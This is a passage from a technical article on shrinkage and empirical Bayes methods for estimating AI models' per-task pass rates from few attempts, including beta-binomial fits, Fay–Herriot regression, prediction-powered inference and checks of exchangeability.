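| Method | Own-data weight | Reduction if true strength is 10 | Reduction if true strength is 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0 | 0% | 85% |
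| Moments | 0.13 | 22% | 87% |
| Adjusted likelihood | 0.5 | 50% | 71% |

The adjusted fit seems the best choice here because it loses little if the categories are nearly alike and gains a lot if they aren't. An evaluator without software for this fit could instead use a prior strength from earlier runs with the same categories.

The opposite problem occurs when every task has either all passes or all failures. The moment formula then gives a slightly negative prior strength. Setting it to zero would leave the raw rates unchanged, so a task with five failures would keep a pass rate of exactly 0, which five attempts can't establish. Tak and colleagues prove that their method needs at least two units, here tasks, with both passes and failures. If a run has fewer such tasks, the evaluator again needs a prior from elsewhere, such as one fitted to similar models on the same benchmark.

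### The procedure

The following steps fit the model by the method of moments when every task has the same number of attempts, m, which must be at least two. For categories, m is the number of questions in each category.

```
rate[i]  = passes[i] / m                    for each of K tasks
mean     = average of rate
V        = sum of (rate[i] - mean)^2 / (K - 1)
luck     = mean * (1 - mean) / m            # if all true rates were equal

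if V = 0 or V <= luck:
    use an adjusted likelihood or a prior from earlier runs
else:
    strength = (mean * (1 - mean) - V) / (V - luck)
    if strength <= 0:
        use a prior from similar models
    else:
        weight      = m / (m + strength)
        estimate[i] = mean + weight * (rate[i] - mean)
```

An evaluator should report the mean, the prior strength and the number of tasks along with the estimates, so readers can see how far each rate moved. The procedure treats a and b as known once it has estimated them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

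### Why not use James-Stein?

The James-Stein estimator worked well on batters with 45 at-bats each, but its assumptions fail with five attempts per task. Efron and Morris's arcsine transformation is meant to make the variance due to luck equal 1 for every task, but with five attempts it is about 1.5 when the true pass rate is 0.5, 1.7 when the rate is 0.8, and only 0.2 when the rate is 0.99.

On the ten tasks, the transformed version of James-Stein gives each task's own data a weight of 0.89, close to the beta-binomial weight. But the transformation stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so converting the estimates back almost undoes the shrinkage there. A task with no passes in five attempts gets an estimate of 0.009, compared with 0.08 from the beta-binomial model. James-Stein on the raw rates counts some real differences between tasks as luck if the evaluator assumes a luck variance of ȳ(1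 − ȳ)/m for every task. The weight then falls to 0.76, and the same task gets an estimate of 0.14.

With 12 attempts, Brown's version of the transformation gives approximately normal results for true pass rates between about 0.25 and 0.75, but many benchmark tasks have pass rates outside that range.

Modelling the counts directly has less of an advantage when there are many trials. *Optimal shrinkage estimation of mean parameters in family of distributions* (2016) includes a binomial mixture model in a comparison on Brown's 2005 baseball data. The model scored 0.588 for all players together, worse than James-Stein's 0.525 in Brown's test (lower is better). For nonpitchers, it scored 0.314, better than James-Stein's 0.359. For categories with dozens of questions and middling pass rates, either modelling the counts directly or using James-Stein is reasonable.

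### A fixed prior or a fitted one

Some evaluators choose a and b in advance. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, use a uniform prior, with a = b = 1, for each question. The estimate is then

(1 + passes) / (2 + attempts)

Taking the posterior mean under a uniform Beta(1, 1) prior is equivalent to adding one pass and one failure to each task's results. This method needs no fitting, works even with one attempt per task, and never gives an estimate of exactly 0 or 1. But the prior's strength is always 2 and its mean is always 0.5, regardless of the results on other tasks.

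Hariri and colleagues prove that, with equal attempts, this prior ranks models in exactly the same order as their average accuracy. Averaging the estimates over all tasks gives

average estimate = 1/(m + 2) + m/(m + 2) × average accuracy

Shrinkage multiplies every model's accuracy by the same positive number and adds the same constant, so the models' order can't change. But with five attempts per task, a model with an accuracy of 0.90 gets an average estimate of 0.79, so an evaluator should still report the raw average as the benchmark score.

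With a uniform prior, ranking models by their average posterior mean can differ from ranking them by accuracy when they have different numbers of attempts per task. A model with an accuracy of 0.80 from two attempts per task would have an average posterior mean of 0.65, while one with an accuracy of 0.75 from five attempts would have 0.68 and rank higher. Fitting a separate prior to each model by the method of moments avoids this because it leaves each model's average unchanged.

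Hariri and colleagues ran 11 models 80 times on each problem from four mathematics competitions and measured how many attempts per problem it took for the ranking to settle. On one competition, their method needed 27 on average, while the best version of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, needed about 49. On another, the figures were 44 and about 70. Their method ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, so the faster settling is an advantage of average accuracy over pass@k, and the prior contributes nothing to it. They also used average accuracy to produce the final ranking against which they judged each method, which favours methods that measure the same thing.

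The choice of prior matters more for individual tasks. The table gives the average squared error of three estimates, assuming that the fitted distribution is correct. The last column uses the distribution that Zhou and colleagues fitted to GPT-4.1, with a = 0.17 and b = 0.11.

| Estimate | Ten tasks, 5 attempts | Eight categories, 10 questions | GPT-4.1 on programming problems, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
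| Raw rate | 0.0220 | 0.0224 | 0.0104 |
| Uniform prior | 0.0227 | 0.0163 | 0.0215 |
| Fitted prior | 0.0190 | 0.0029 | 0.0099 |

On the programming problems, the uniform prior would double the error of the raw rates. Most of the true rates are close to 0 or 1, and the prior pulls every estimate toward 0.5. A problem that fails all five attempts gets an estimate of 0.14, while the fitted distribution implies an average of about 0.03. For the categories, the uniform prior helps, but it shrinks the estimates far too little. The comparison somewhat favors the fitted prior, because in practice we would have to estimate a and b from the same limited data. With only a handful of tasks, a fixed prior may be safer, particularly one based on earlier runs of the same benchmark.

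A beta prior of either kind can also have the wrong shape. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues found that adding a separate group to the model for tasks with a pass rate of zero was particularly useful when many rates were close to zero.

Results from an earlier version of a model can provide a different prior for each question. Hariri and colleagues tested this on eight simulated models with 30 questions each, adding the old versions' passes and failures to the uniform prior. A few old attempts per question improved the ranking when the new models had few attempts of their own. With 16 old attempts, the most they tested, the old results helped at first but made the ranking worse as new results accumulated, because they kept pulling the estimates toward the old versions' pass rates. The method gives old and new attempts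 equal weight, even though the model may have changed.

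## Shrinking toward categories and predictions

Fitting a single beta distribution to all the tasks in a run treats them as exchangeable. Evaluators usually know something that breaks this assumption, such as each task's subject, its expected length or how often earlier models passed it. Shrinkage can still work if the tasks are exchangeable once the estimates account for that knowledge, which is called conditional exchangeability. The earlier example, in which tasks marked "hard" were exchangeable only with one another, is a simple case.

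### Separate averages for groups of tasks

In the earlier example with equal numbers of short and long tasks, the model passed 80% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones. Suppose the true pass rates within each group have a standard deviation of 0.2. The table shows the estimates for long tasks using one beta distribution for the whole benchmark and using a separate one for long tasks.

| | One prior for all tasks | Separate prior for long tasks |
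|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Prior strength | 1.4 | 4.25 |
| Own-data weight with five attempts | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Estimate for a long task with 3 passes in 5 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Estimate for an untried long task | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The separate prior shrinks the estimate toward a more suitable average. It also shrinks the estimate more, because the spread among tasks no longer includes the gap between short and long ones. Brown similarly used separate means for pitchers and nonpitchers in baseball.

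Separate averages work less well when the groups are small, because the averages are themselves noisy. Sorting 500 tasks by ten subjects, three difficulty levels and three lengths, for example, gives 90 groups of five or six tasks each. A regression that adds up one effect for each subject, level and length needs only 14 coefficients. It can also use continuous variables, such as earlier models' pass rates.

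### The Fay–Herriot model

Survey statisticians developed small area estimation for surveys that are large overall but include only a few people from each place. Its standard model comes from Robert Fay and Roger Herriot, who used it in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places from US census data. In an AI evaluation, the places are categories of tasks. The model has two parts:

direct estimate = true rate + sampling error, with variance d

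true rate = regression prediction + leftover difference, with variance σ²

The leftover differences are what the regression can't explain. The model treats them as exchangeable, which is a much weaker assumption than treating the rates themselves as exchangeable. The estimate is again a weighted average:

estimate = w × direct estimate + (1 − w) × prediction, where w = σ²/(σ² + d)

Suppose a model answers 4 of 10 questions in a category correctly. The direct estimate is 0.40, with a variance of 0.4 × 0.6/10 = 0.024. A regression on the other categories predicts 0.55, and the leftover variance is 0.006, so true rates typically differ from their predictions by about 8 percentage points. Then

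w = 0.006/(0.006 + 0.024) = 0.2

estimate = 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.52

If the model had answered 40 of 100 questions correctly, d would be 0.0024, the own-data weight would be 0.71, and the estimate would be 0.44. For a category with no results, the estimate equals the prediction.

The evaluator has to estimate σ² from the misses, meaning the gaps between direct estimates and predictions. One standard method chooses the σ² that satisfies

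sum of (direct estimate − prediction)²/(σ² + d) = number of categories − number of regression coefficients

The regression weights each category by 1/(σ² + d), so software alternates between fitting the regression and updating σ². If the misses are smaller than sampling error alone would produce, the estimate of σ² is zero and every category's estimate equals its prediction. An adjusted likelihood can prevent this, as it does for the beta-binomial model.

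The model also treats sampling errors as roughly normal. Kawano and colleagues point out that this approximation is weakest in the smallest categories, whose estimates are shrunk the most. If all ten answers in a category are correct, the usual formula gives d = 0, so w = 1 and the estimate stays at 1.00.

A beta prior centred on the prediction avoids this problem. A beta distribution with mean 0.55 and variance 0.006 has a prior strength of 0.55 × 0.45/0.006 − 1, or 40.25. With 4 passes in 10, the estimate is (22.1 + 4)/(40.25 + 10) = 0.52, the same as before. With 10 passes in 10, it is 0.64. The same calculation works for individual tasks with a few attempts each.

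### A broad test on language models

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, ran what seems to be the first broad test of this approach on language models. They used the same weighted average but replaced the linear regression with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Its inputs were the average embedding of a category's questions (a list of numbers representing their text), the model's average confidence in its answers, and indicators for the model and the type of task. They estimated the leftover variance as

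σ² = average of [(direct estimate − prediction)² − d], or zero if this is negative

A regression this flexible can fit the luck in the rates it learns from. Its misses would then look too small, and so would σ². Fogliato and colleagues avoided this with cross-fitting:

1. Estimate the sampling variance d for every category.
2. Split the categories into two halves.
3. Fit the regression to the first half, predict the rates in the second half, and estimate σ² from the misses there.
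4. Combine the predictions and direct estimates in the second half.
5. Swap the halves and repeat.

The main test covered 12 multiple-choice datasets and four small open models. Eight datasets already had questions grouped by topic or task type, and for the other four the researchers grouped questions with similar embeddings. They repeatedly drew small samples and compared the estimates with each model's accuracy on the full dataset. On average, the combined estimates had a mean squared error 30% below that of the direct estimates and 20% below that of the regression predictions.

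Another experiment used the same number of questions in every category. The table gives the median error across datasets relative to the direct estimate, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Questions per category | Regression alone | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

Direct estimates improve as the number of questions grows, but any bias in the regression remains. The combined estimate keeps an advantage because it then gives the regression less weight.

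The direct estimate was the most accurate in one case, on BIG-bench tasks that require a model to produce an exact answer. Its mean squared error was 0.0010, compared with 0.0195 for the regression and 0.0016 for the combination. The typical error was therefore 3.2 percentage points for the direct estimate and 4.0 for the combination. With average errors of this size, the formula should have made the combination slightly more accurate than the direct estimate, so one of its assumptions probably failed. For example, it uses a single σ² for all categories, but the regression's errors may have been much larger than σ² implies in some of the noisier categories.

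The combination also needs enough categories. In a separate test on data about people, the regression alone did better than the combination on the two datasets with fewer than ten groups. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that so few groups may give a poor fit for both the regression and σ².

Removing the model indicators or the confidence scores increased the regression's error most, while the embeddings and task features contributed little. Its predictions for a given model hardly varied between categories. Much of the 30% gain therefore probably came from something close to shrinking toward each model's own average, which works when a model performs similarly across a dataset's topics.

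### Prediction-powered inference

A predictor can also help within a category. Suppose a category has 250 questions and the evaluator tries a random 25 of them. The new model passes 15, for a direct estimate of 0.60. Earlier models passed 50% of attempts at all 250 questions but 56% at the sampled 25, so the sample was probably a little too easy. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects for this:

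estimate = 0.60 + (0.50 − 0.56) = 0.54

AIPW makes the same kind of correction. PPI uses the predictor as it stands, so it assumes that a difference of 6 points in the predictor means a difference of 6 points in the new model's pass rate. Tuned PPI estimates a slope λ instead:

estimate = sample mean + λ × (mean prediction on all questions − mean prediction on sampled questions)

If y is the new model's result on a question and f is the prediction, the variance of this estimate is proportional to

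variance of y − 2λ × covariance of y and f + λ² × variance of f

The best λ is therefore the covariance of y and f divided by the variance of f, which is the slope from regressing y on f. Using this λ reduces the estimate's variance by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between y and f. Untuned PPI sets λ to 1, so it does better than the direct estimate only if the best λ is above one half. Survey statisticians have long used the tuned version, which they call the generalized regression estimator.

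Categories with few results give noisy corrections, and data from other categories can show how the predictor relates to the results. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, prove that with large samples, learning this relationship improves on tuned PPI only if it is nonlinear. Tuning already adjusts the scale of the predictions, and adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the estimate because it changes both means equally. A curve can help if, for example, human graders rate answers that a judge scored 60 and 80 almost the same, but rate those scored 80 and 90 differently. Emmenegger and colleagues fit the curve on the other categories and then correct its predictions with the category's own results, so a curve that doesn't suit the category won't bias its estimate.

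PPI's estimate stays noisy unless the predictor is accurate on individual questions, even if the predictor's average for the category is almost exactly right. Shrinkage can overcome this limit, so *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) uses predictions twice, first to reduce the noise in each category's estimate and then as the value to shrink toward.

Their formulas for a simple normal model show how the gains combine. Suppose the direct estimates have a variance of 0.024, which a question-level predictor would halve. Suppose also that the true category rates have a variance of 0.0167 and a correlation of 0.8 with the predictor's category averages. Regressing the true rates on those averages then leaves an unexplained variance of (1 − 0.8²) × 0.0167 = 0.006. The table shows the resulting mean squared errors.

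| | Direct estimates | After halving the noise |
|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 0.0240 | 0.0120 |
| Shrinkage toward the plain average | 0.0098 | 0.0070 |
| Shrinkage toward the prediction | 0.0048 | 0.0040 |

In this example, shrinking toward the plain average already helps a lot because the true rates are fairly close together compared with the noise. On a real benchmark, the true rates may be much further apart.

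### Phi-4 on 34 task types

Kawano and colleagues tested these methods on results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 task types from five benchmarks, which covered reasoning puzzles, graduate-level science, instruction following, competition mathematics and reasoning about long stories. The full set had 9,324 questions. In the main test, they drew 10% of the questions at random within each task type, about 27 per type, and repeated this 100 times. They knew phi-4's result on every question, so they could calculate each method's actual error.

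They compared three kinds of auxiliary information, meaning data available for every question, including those outside the sample:

- the answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics specialist, marked right or wrong
- the answers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small general model, marked the same way
- historical difficulty, the share of about 2,200 earlier models that answered the question correctly

Across questions, these correlated with phi-4's results at 0.31, 0.33 and 0.61. None of the earlier models was phi-4 or a version of it.

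Kawano and colleagues' prediction-powered smoothing applies the Fay–Herriot model to tuned PPI estimates. Its regression uses the auxiliary information averaged over all questions in each task type. Taxonomy smoothing adds a shared effect for each benchmark, so if the regression predicts too high a rate for most of the mathematics types, the model lowers the predicted rates for all of them. The model uses the data to estimate how much benchmarks differ, and the shared effects stay near zero if they hardly differ.

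The table gives the root mean squared error, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Method | Mathematics specialist | Small general model | Historical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Direct, shrunk toward the plain average | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Untuned PPI | 0.106 | 0.105 | 0.074 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.074 |
| Fay–Herriot on direct estimates | 0.078 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
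| Prediction-powered smoothing | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.061 |
| With taxonomy smoothing | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.059 |

The best method reduced the error from 0.082 to 0.059, a 47% reduction in mean squared error. Doubling the number of sampled questions would have reduced the direct estimate's error to 0.056, so good auxiliary information helped nearly as much as twice the data.

Shrinking toward the plain average barely helped. The five benchmarks test very different abilities, so phi-4's true rates probably varied between task types by far more than 8 points, the typical error of the direct estimates. Each task type's own data would then get a weight close to 1. Fogliato and colleagues analysed each dataset separately, often with fewer questions per category, which may explain why something close to an average worked better for them.

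In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), James-Stein shrinkage of AI forecasts toward the mean of each cluster of questions also didn't meaningfully improve accuracy. Such shrinkage can reduce random variation between a model's runs, but it can't remove an error that all the runs share.

Untuned PPI made the estimates worse when either single model was the predictor. It helps only when the best slope is above one half, and the best slopes for these models were about a third. With historical difficulty as the predictor, the best slope was close to 1, so tuning made no difference.

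The two single models predicted individual results about equally well, but the general model was much more useful in the regression. It reduced the error of the Fay–Herriot estimates to 0.072, compared with 0.078 for the specialist. The specialist did well on mathematics but poorly on instruction following, so its averages were misleading about phi-4's strengths. Taxonomy smoothing corrected much of this, so it helped most with the specialist.

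Phi-4 is only one model, and other models may gain more or less. But the test didn't rely on results from later models, since the auxiliary information came from the older half of the leaderboard's models and phi-4 was in the newer half.

### Which predictors an evaluator can use

These results most strongly support using earlier models' pass rates. This requires those models' results on each question, not just their overall scores. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) released the collection that Kawano and colleagues used, with results for over 4,400 models on more than 21,500 questions. Private benchmarks and new agent tasks often lack such results. Earlier models' pass rates are also less useful on very hard benchmarks, because every question that all those models failed has a rate of zero, even if the new model can answer some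 of them.

For agent tasks, the time a skilled person needs is often a sensible predictor. It is available before the run, so it can also improve estimates for tasks the agent never reached. The logarithm of the time is usually better than the time itself, since going from five minutes to ten probably changes the difficulty more than going from 240 minutes to 245. Time can be a poor predictor for tasks that are long but routine, such as copying hundreds of entries from one file to another.

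A benchmark's difficulty labels take almost no work to use, but they reflect what its authors expected to be hard, which may differ from what is hard for a model. The regression estimates how much the labels matter for the model being tested, and if they don't matter, their coefficients should be near zero. Giving each label its own coefficient is safer than coding easy, medium and hard as 1, 2 and 3, because the gap between easy and medium may not equal the gap between medium and hard. With only a few tasks or categories, though, each additional coefficient makes the predictions noisier.

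An AI judge needs a response to grade, so it can reduce human grading but can't help with tasks the model hasn't attempted. Kawano and colleagues used gpt-5-nano to predict users' ratings of 68,371 responses in PRISM conversations, for about six dollars in total. The judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.40 with individual ratings, but 0.93 with the average ratings of 63 categories. Each category combined one of 21 models with one of three conversation types, and averaging over hundreds of responses cancelled most of the judge's individual errors.

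Smoothing with the judge alone reduced the typical error only from 2.5 to 2.3 rating points. Adding information about each response, such as its length and whether the user had chosen it over the alternatives, reduced it to 1.5. The users' choices probably account for much of that gain, since people rated the responses they chose far higher, and many evaluations don't record anything similar. Taxonomy smoothing reduced the error to 1.9 when the judge was the only predictor, but increased it from 1.5 to 1.7 when the model also used the additional information. Kawano and colleagues choose between such models with a cross-validation score.

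### When the new model has different strengths

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, regressions on earlier models' results estimated stronger models' overall scores poorly. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found the same on benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 10% of the questions and the results of 30 earlier models. The table shows the typical error in percentage points when the earlier models resembled the new ones, when the earlier models came only from the weaker half and the new ones from the top 30%, and when the new ones came from a family not represented among the earlier models.

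| Method | Similar models | Much stronger models | New family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on chosen questions | 1.9 | 11.4 | 1.9 |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Mean of a random sample | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.3 |

The regression lost almost no accuracy on models from a new family, but on much stronger models its error was three times that of the plain mean. It had been fitted to weaker models, and it assumed the same relationship between sampled results and full scores for stronger ones. AIPW did much better because it fits its predictions to the new model's own results.

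Zhang and colleagues measured similarity more directly, by how often two models pass and fail the same questions beyond the agreement their overall scores would produce by chance. Most methods were less accurate for models with low similarity to the earlier ones. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, AIPW with 50 questions did better on average than the plain mean with 100, but worse for the least similar models.

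The Fay–Herriot model is less vulnerable to a general improvement because the evaluator fits the regression to the new model's direct estimates. If the new model is 20 points better in every category, the regression's constant rises by about 20 points and the predictions remain useful. Adding old passes and failures directly to the prior, as Hariri and colleagues did, does not adjust for such an improvement.

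But refitting the regression doesn't help much when the new model has improved in only one category. Suppose its developer trained it heavily on chemistry, raising its true rate there to 0.85, while the regression still predicts 0.55. With ten questions and the earlier own-data weight of 0.2, the average estimate would be

0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.61

This estimate is 24 points too low. The problem would be hard to detect from the ten results, because a 30-point gap between the direct estimate and the prediction is less than two standard deviations when d is 0.024 and σ² is 0.006. An evaluator who knows about the chemistry training could add it to the regression if it affects several categories, or report the direct estimate for chemistry if it affects only that one.

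Wu and colleagues take a different precaution when estimating the overall score: they correct for prediction errors on the sampled questions. They use earlier models' results to learn which abilities each question requires, and first assume that the new model has the average abilities of the earlier ones. They warn that this assumption may be inaccurate as models evolve, so they update their estimate of the new model's abilities after every result. The correction keeps the score estimate unbiased even if the predictions are poor, though poor predictions make it less precise. In their tests, the method needed up to five times fewer questions than uniform sampling for an equally narrow interval. This gain depends on having hundreds of results to correct the overall score, and a category with ten questions has at most ten.

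## Checking whether the tasks are exchangeable

Every shrinkage estimate, including one based on a regression, treats some differences between tasks as exchangeable. This assumption can fail in several ways, most of which show up in the results. Some failures only waste information, but others can make the shrunken rates less accurate than the raw ones.

### Exchangeable does not mean alike

Tasks are exchangeable when the evaluator knows nothing beforehand that sets one apart from the others. People often object to shrinkage on the grounds that unrelated tasks should never inform one another, so a model's results on database bugs should not change the estimate for a translation task. This objection rests on reading exchangeability as a claim that the tasks resemble one another.

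Suppose a model has failed every attempt at 39 randomly chosen tasks and hasn't started the fortieth. Anyone who would bet on another failure is using the first 39 tasks to predict the fortieth, even if the tasks have no subject matter in common. The earlier results show which pass rates are common for this model on this benchmark, though not what the fortieth task contains.

Estimates for unrelated tasks also borrow little from one another if the pass rates are widely scattered, because the estimated weight on each task's own data is then close to 1. For normal data with 18 units whose true values vary a hundred times as much as luck, the bound from Efron and Morris guarantees only a 0.7% reduction in total error, so shrinkage would help little but would not increase the total error.

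The objection does hold for someone who knows more, such as a benchmark's author who remembers which tasks took days to solve. The author should use separate averages or a regression, even though the same tasks can be exchangeable for a newcomer.

### One exceptional task

Roberto Clemente's early batting average in 1970 was 0.400. Shrinkage lowered it to 0.290, and he hit 0.346 over the rest of the season. Efron and Morris knew from other years that he was an exceptional hitter, so for them the 18 players in their data were not exchangeable. The estimator did not use that knowledge and lowered his average by about one and a half standard errors.

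Efron and Morris's remedy, limited translation, caps how far an estimate can move from the observation. It uses the James-Stein estimate when that lies within the cap and otherwise stops at the cap. They tried a tight cap of 0.68 standard errors and a looser one that works out to about 0.92.

| | Raw | Tight cap | Loose cap | James-Stein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente (later 0.346) | 0.400 | 0.351 | 0.334 | 0.290 |
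| Munson (later 0.316) | 0.178 | 0.218 | 0.233 | 0.244 |
| Total squared error, 18 players | 17.6 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The loose cap had the lowest total error for these players. The tight cap did slightly worse than James-Stein, but its worst case is much better. With James-Stein, the expected squared error for a single player can reach 4.60 times that of the raw average. The tight cap lowers this limit to 1.52 times while keeping 80% of the expected reduction in error.

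Both caps made Thurman Munson's estimate worse by keeping it closer to his early average, which was low because of bad luck. A cap limits shrinkage for unlucky players as well as exceptional ones, so it helps only when real exceptions are common enough or important enough.

In a test for dangerous capabilities, a single task with an unusually high pass rate can be the most important result. Suppose a model gets five attempts at each of 400 hacking tasks. It fails every attempt at 349 of them, passes one attempt at each of 50, and passes four of five attempts at the last. The method of moments gives a prior strength of 32 and an own-data weight of 0.13. The estimate for the last task is therefore 0.13, although its observed pass rate is 0.8, so anyone who looks only for estimates above 0.5 will miss it.

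This failure is detectable. Under the fitted beta distribution, a run of 400 tasks would contain a task with four or more passes only about one time in 40. With a cap of 0.68 standard errors, the task's estimate would stay at about 0.68. (For five passes in five, the usual standard error is zero, so the cap would leave the estimate at exactly 1.)

Running the task again is better than relying on either estimate. In 20 fresh attempts, the model would pass about 16 if its true rate were 0.8 and about 3 if it were 0.13. The evaluator should estimate the rate from the fresh attempts alone, because the task was chosen for its results on the first five.

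### Piles of tasks at 0% and 100%

Agents often pass all or none of their attempts at a task. The table shows results from four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, as run by Bjarnason and colleagues; *Bank-World* (2026), which tests banking workflows; *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests code for video games; and *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests operations research, such as scheduling and routing.

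| Agent's model and type of task | Tasks | Attempts | Never passed | Sometimes passed | Always passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, software bugs | 500 | 5 | 47% | 37% | 16% |
| Devstral-2, software bugs | 500 | 5 | 24% | 27% | 49% |
| Opus, banking | 25 | 8 | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max, game logic | 72 | 3 | 38% | 35% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, operations research | 107 | 3 | 56% | 31% | 13% |

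Not every set of tasks produces piles like these. Milletarì and Kundu compared an original and a fine-tuned version of a model on 507 business tasks, and both versions failed every attempt at only 35 of them. Luck also inflates the piles, especially with three attempts per task.

Piles of tasks with pass rates near 0 and 1 don't alone rule out a beta distribution, because a beta distribution with both parameters below 1 also has piles there. For Devstral-2, a beta distribution fitted to the average pass rate and the share of tasks never passed predicts that the agent will pass 50.0% of tasks on all five attempts, and the actual figure was 49.1%. For DeepSWE-preview, the same method predicts 17.8%, compared with an actual 15.5%, which is a somewhat worse fit but still reasonable.

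The shape matters more when tasks fall into distinct groups. Suppose half the tasks are impossible for a model and it passes the other half exactly 60% of the time. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance has a prior strength of 1.33. With five attempts, it gives quite different estimates from a prior that includes both groups:

| Passes out of 5 | Raw rate | Beta prior | Prior with both groups |
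|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

A single pass proves that a task isn't impossible, so its rate must be 0.60. The beta prior can't represent this. Its estimates have an average squared error of 0.019, compared with 0.024 for the raw rates and 0.002 for estimates from the correct prior. Real benchmarks are never this tidy, but the example shows how much the prior's shape can matter.

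Evaluators can choose among three more flexible priors:

- A zero-inflated prior, which Verine and colleagues tested, adds a group of tasks whose true rate is exactly zero to the beta distribution.
- A mixture prior combines several beta distributions. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* tries one to four and picks the number with a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, though the paper cautions that this criterion may not be the best one.
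- A nonparametric prior assumes no particular shape. The evaluator lists possible rates, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and gives them equal weights. Bayes' rule then gives each task its own posterior weights on the list. The average of these over all tasks becomes the new prior, and the evaluator repeats the calculation until the weights settle.

A more flexible prior needs more tasks, and it still can't recover details that aren't in the results. With five attempts per task, the results consist of six numbers, the shares of tasks with zero through five passes. Only five are independent because the shares sum to one, and many different distributions of pass rates can produce the same shares.

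### Impossible or merely rare

Most importantly, a few attempts aren't enough to tell whether a task with no passes is impossible. A task with a true pass rate of 10% fails five attempts in a row 59% of the time, and even one with a rate of 45% does so about 5% of the time.

In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of changes to a small coding agent, the unmodified agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Modified versions then tried each of those 83 tasks eight more times, and 10 of these 664 attempts (1.5%) passed. The study does not attribute these passes to the modifications, because an agent with a 10% chance of solving a task would fail all eight runs 43% of the time.

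The ten passes fell on only seven tasks. If all 83 tasks had the same pass rate, that much overlap would happen less than 1% of the time, so some tasks must be easier than others. But we can't tell whether the remaining 76 are impossible, because a task with a 5% pass rate would fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time.

The difference between an impossible task and one that is rarely passed hardly matters for a single attempt, since estimates of 0 and 0.01 are nearly the same, but it matters a great deal if users can retry. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 0 for an impossible task and 63% for a task with a 1% pass rate. A fitted zero-inflated prior estimates how many tasks are impossible, but that estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution of pass rates just above zero.

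A pass rate of zero can also mean that the task is broken. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares average pass rates before and after changes to tasks in Terminal-Bench. The rate rose from 0% to 23.3% for installing Windows 3.11, and from 5.0% to 80.0% for writing a program valid in both C and Python. After the changes, at least one of the agents could solve every task. Faults can also raise pass rates. A broken build had caused one task's grader to accept wrong answers, and the task's pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair.

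No prior can correct for such faults, so evaluators should read the transcripts of tasks that every model fails and a sample of those that every model passes. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* reports that in 93% of the unsolved runs the agent submitted a patch that the tests rejected, and that the time limit stopped the agent in only 0.4%. Time limits were therefore not the main cause of failure, but faulty tests could have been.

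### When harder tasks get fewer attempts

A common prior also misleads when the number of attempts is related to the true pass rate, as it was in the 2005 baseball data.

Suppose 60 cheap tasks get five attempts each and have an average true pass rate of 0.70, while 40 costly tasks get two attempts each and average 0.30. Within each group, the true pass rates have a standard deviation of 0.2. A single prior for all 100 tasks has a mean of 0.54 and a strength of about 2.2. The table shows its effect on the costly tasks.

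| | Raw rates | Common prior | Prior for costly tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate (true average 0.30) | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Estimate after 1 pass in 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Average squared error | 0.085 | 0.046 | 0.027 |

The common prior still gives a much lower squared error than the raw rates, but it overestimates pass rates on the costly tasks by 12 points on average and underestimates them on the cheap ones by about 5 points. Someone using these estimates to choose tasks for the model would assign it too many of the costly ones.

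Chen calls this problem precision dependence. In Chen's neighbourhood data, the relationship is reversed. The noisier estimates tend to belong to better places, so a common prior makes them too low instead of too high. In both cases, the number of attempts needs more care than most other information about a task. An evaluator who ignores a difficulty label loses some accuracy, but Chen points out that shrinkage without such information still outperforms the raw estimates. If the evaluator ignores precision, shrinkage is not guaranteed to outperform them, because precision also determines how much each estimate moves.

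Chen's remedy lets the prior change with precision:

1. Use a smooth regression to estimate the mean and spread of the true values at each level of precision.
2. Subtract that mean from each estimate and divide by that spread. The standardised values should no longer depend on precision, so an ordinary empirical Bayes method can estimate the shape of their distribution.
3. Compute the shrunken estimates and convert them back to the original scale.

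If the shape is normal, this reduces to a familiar formula:

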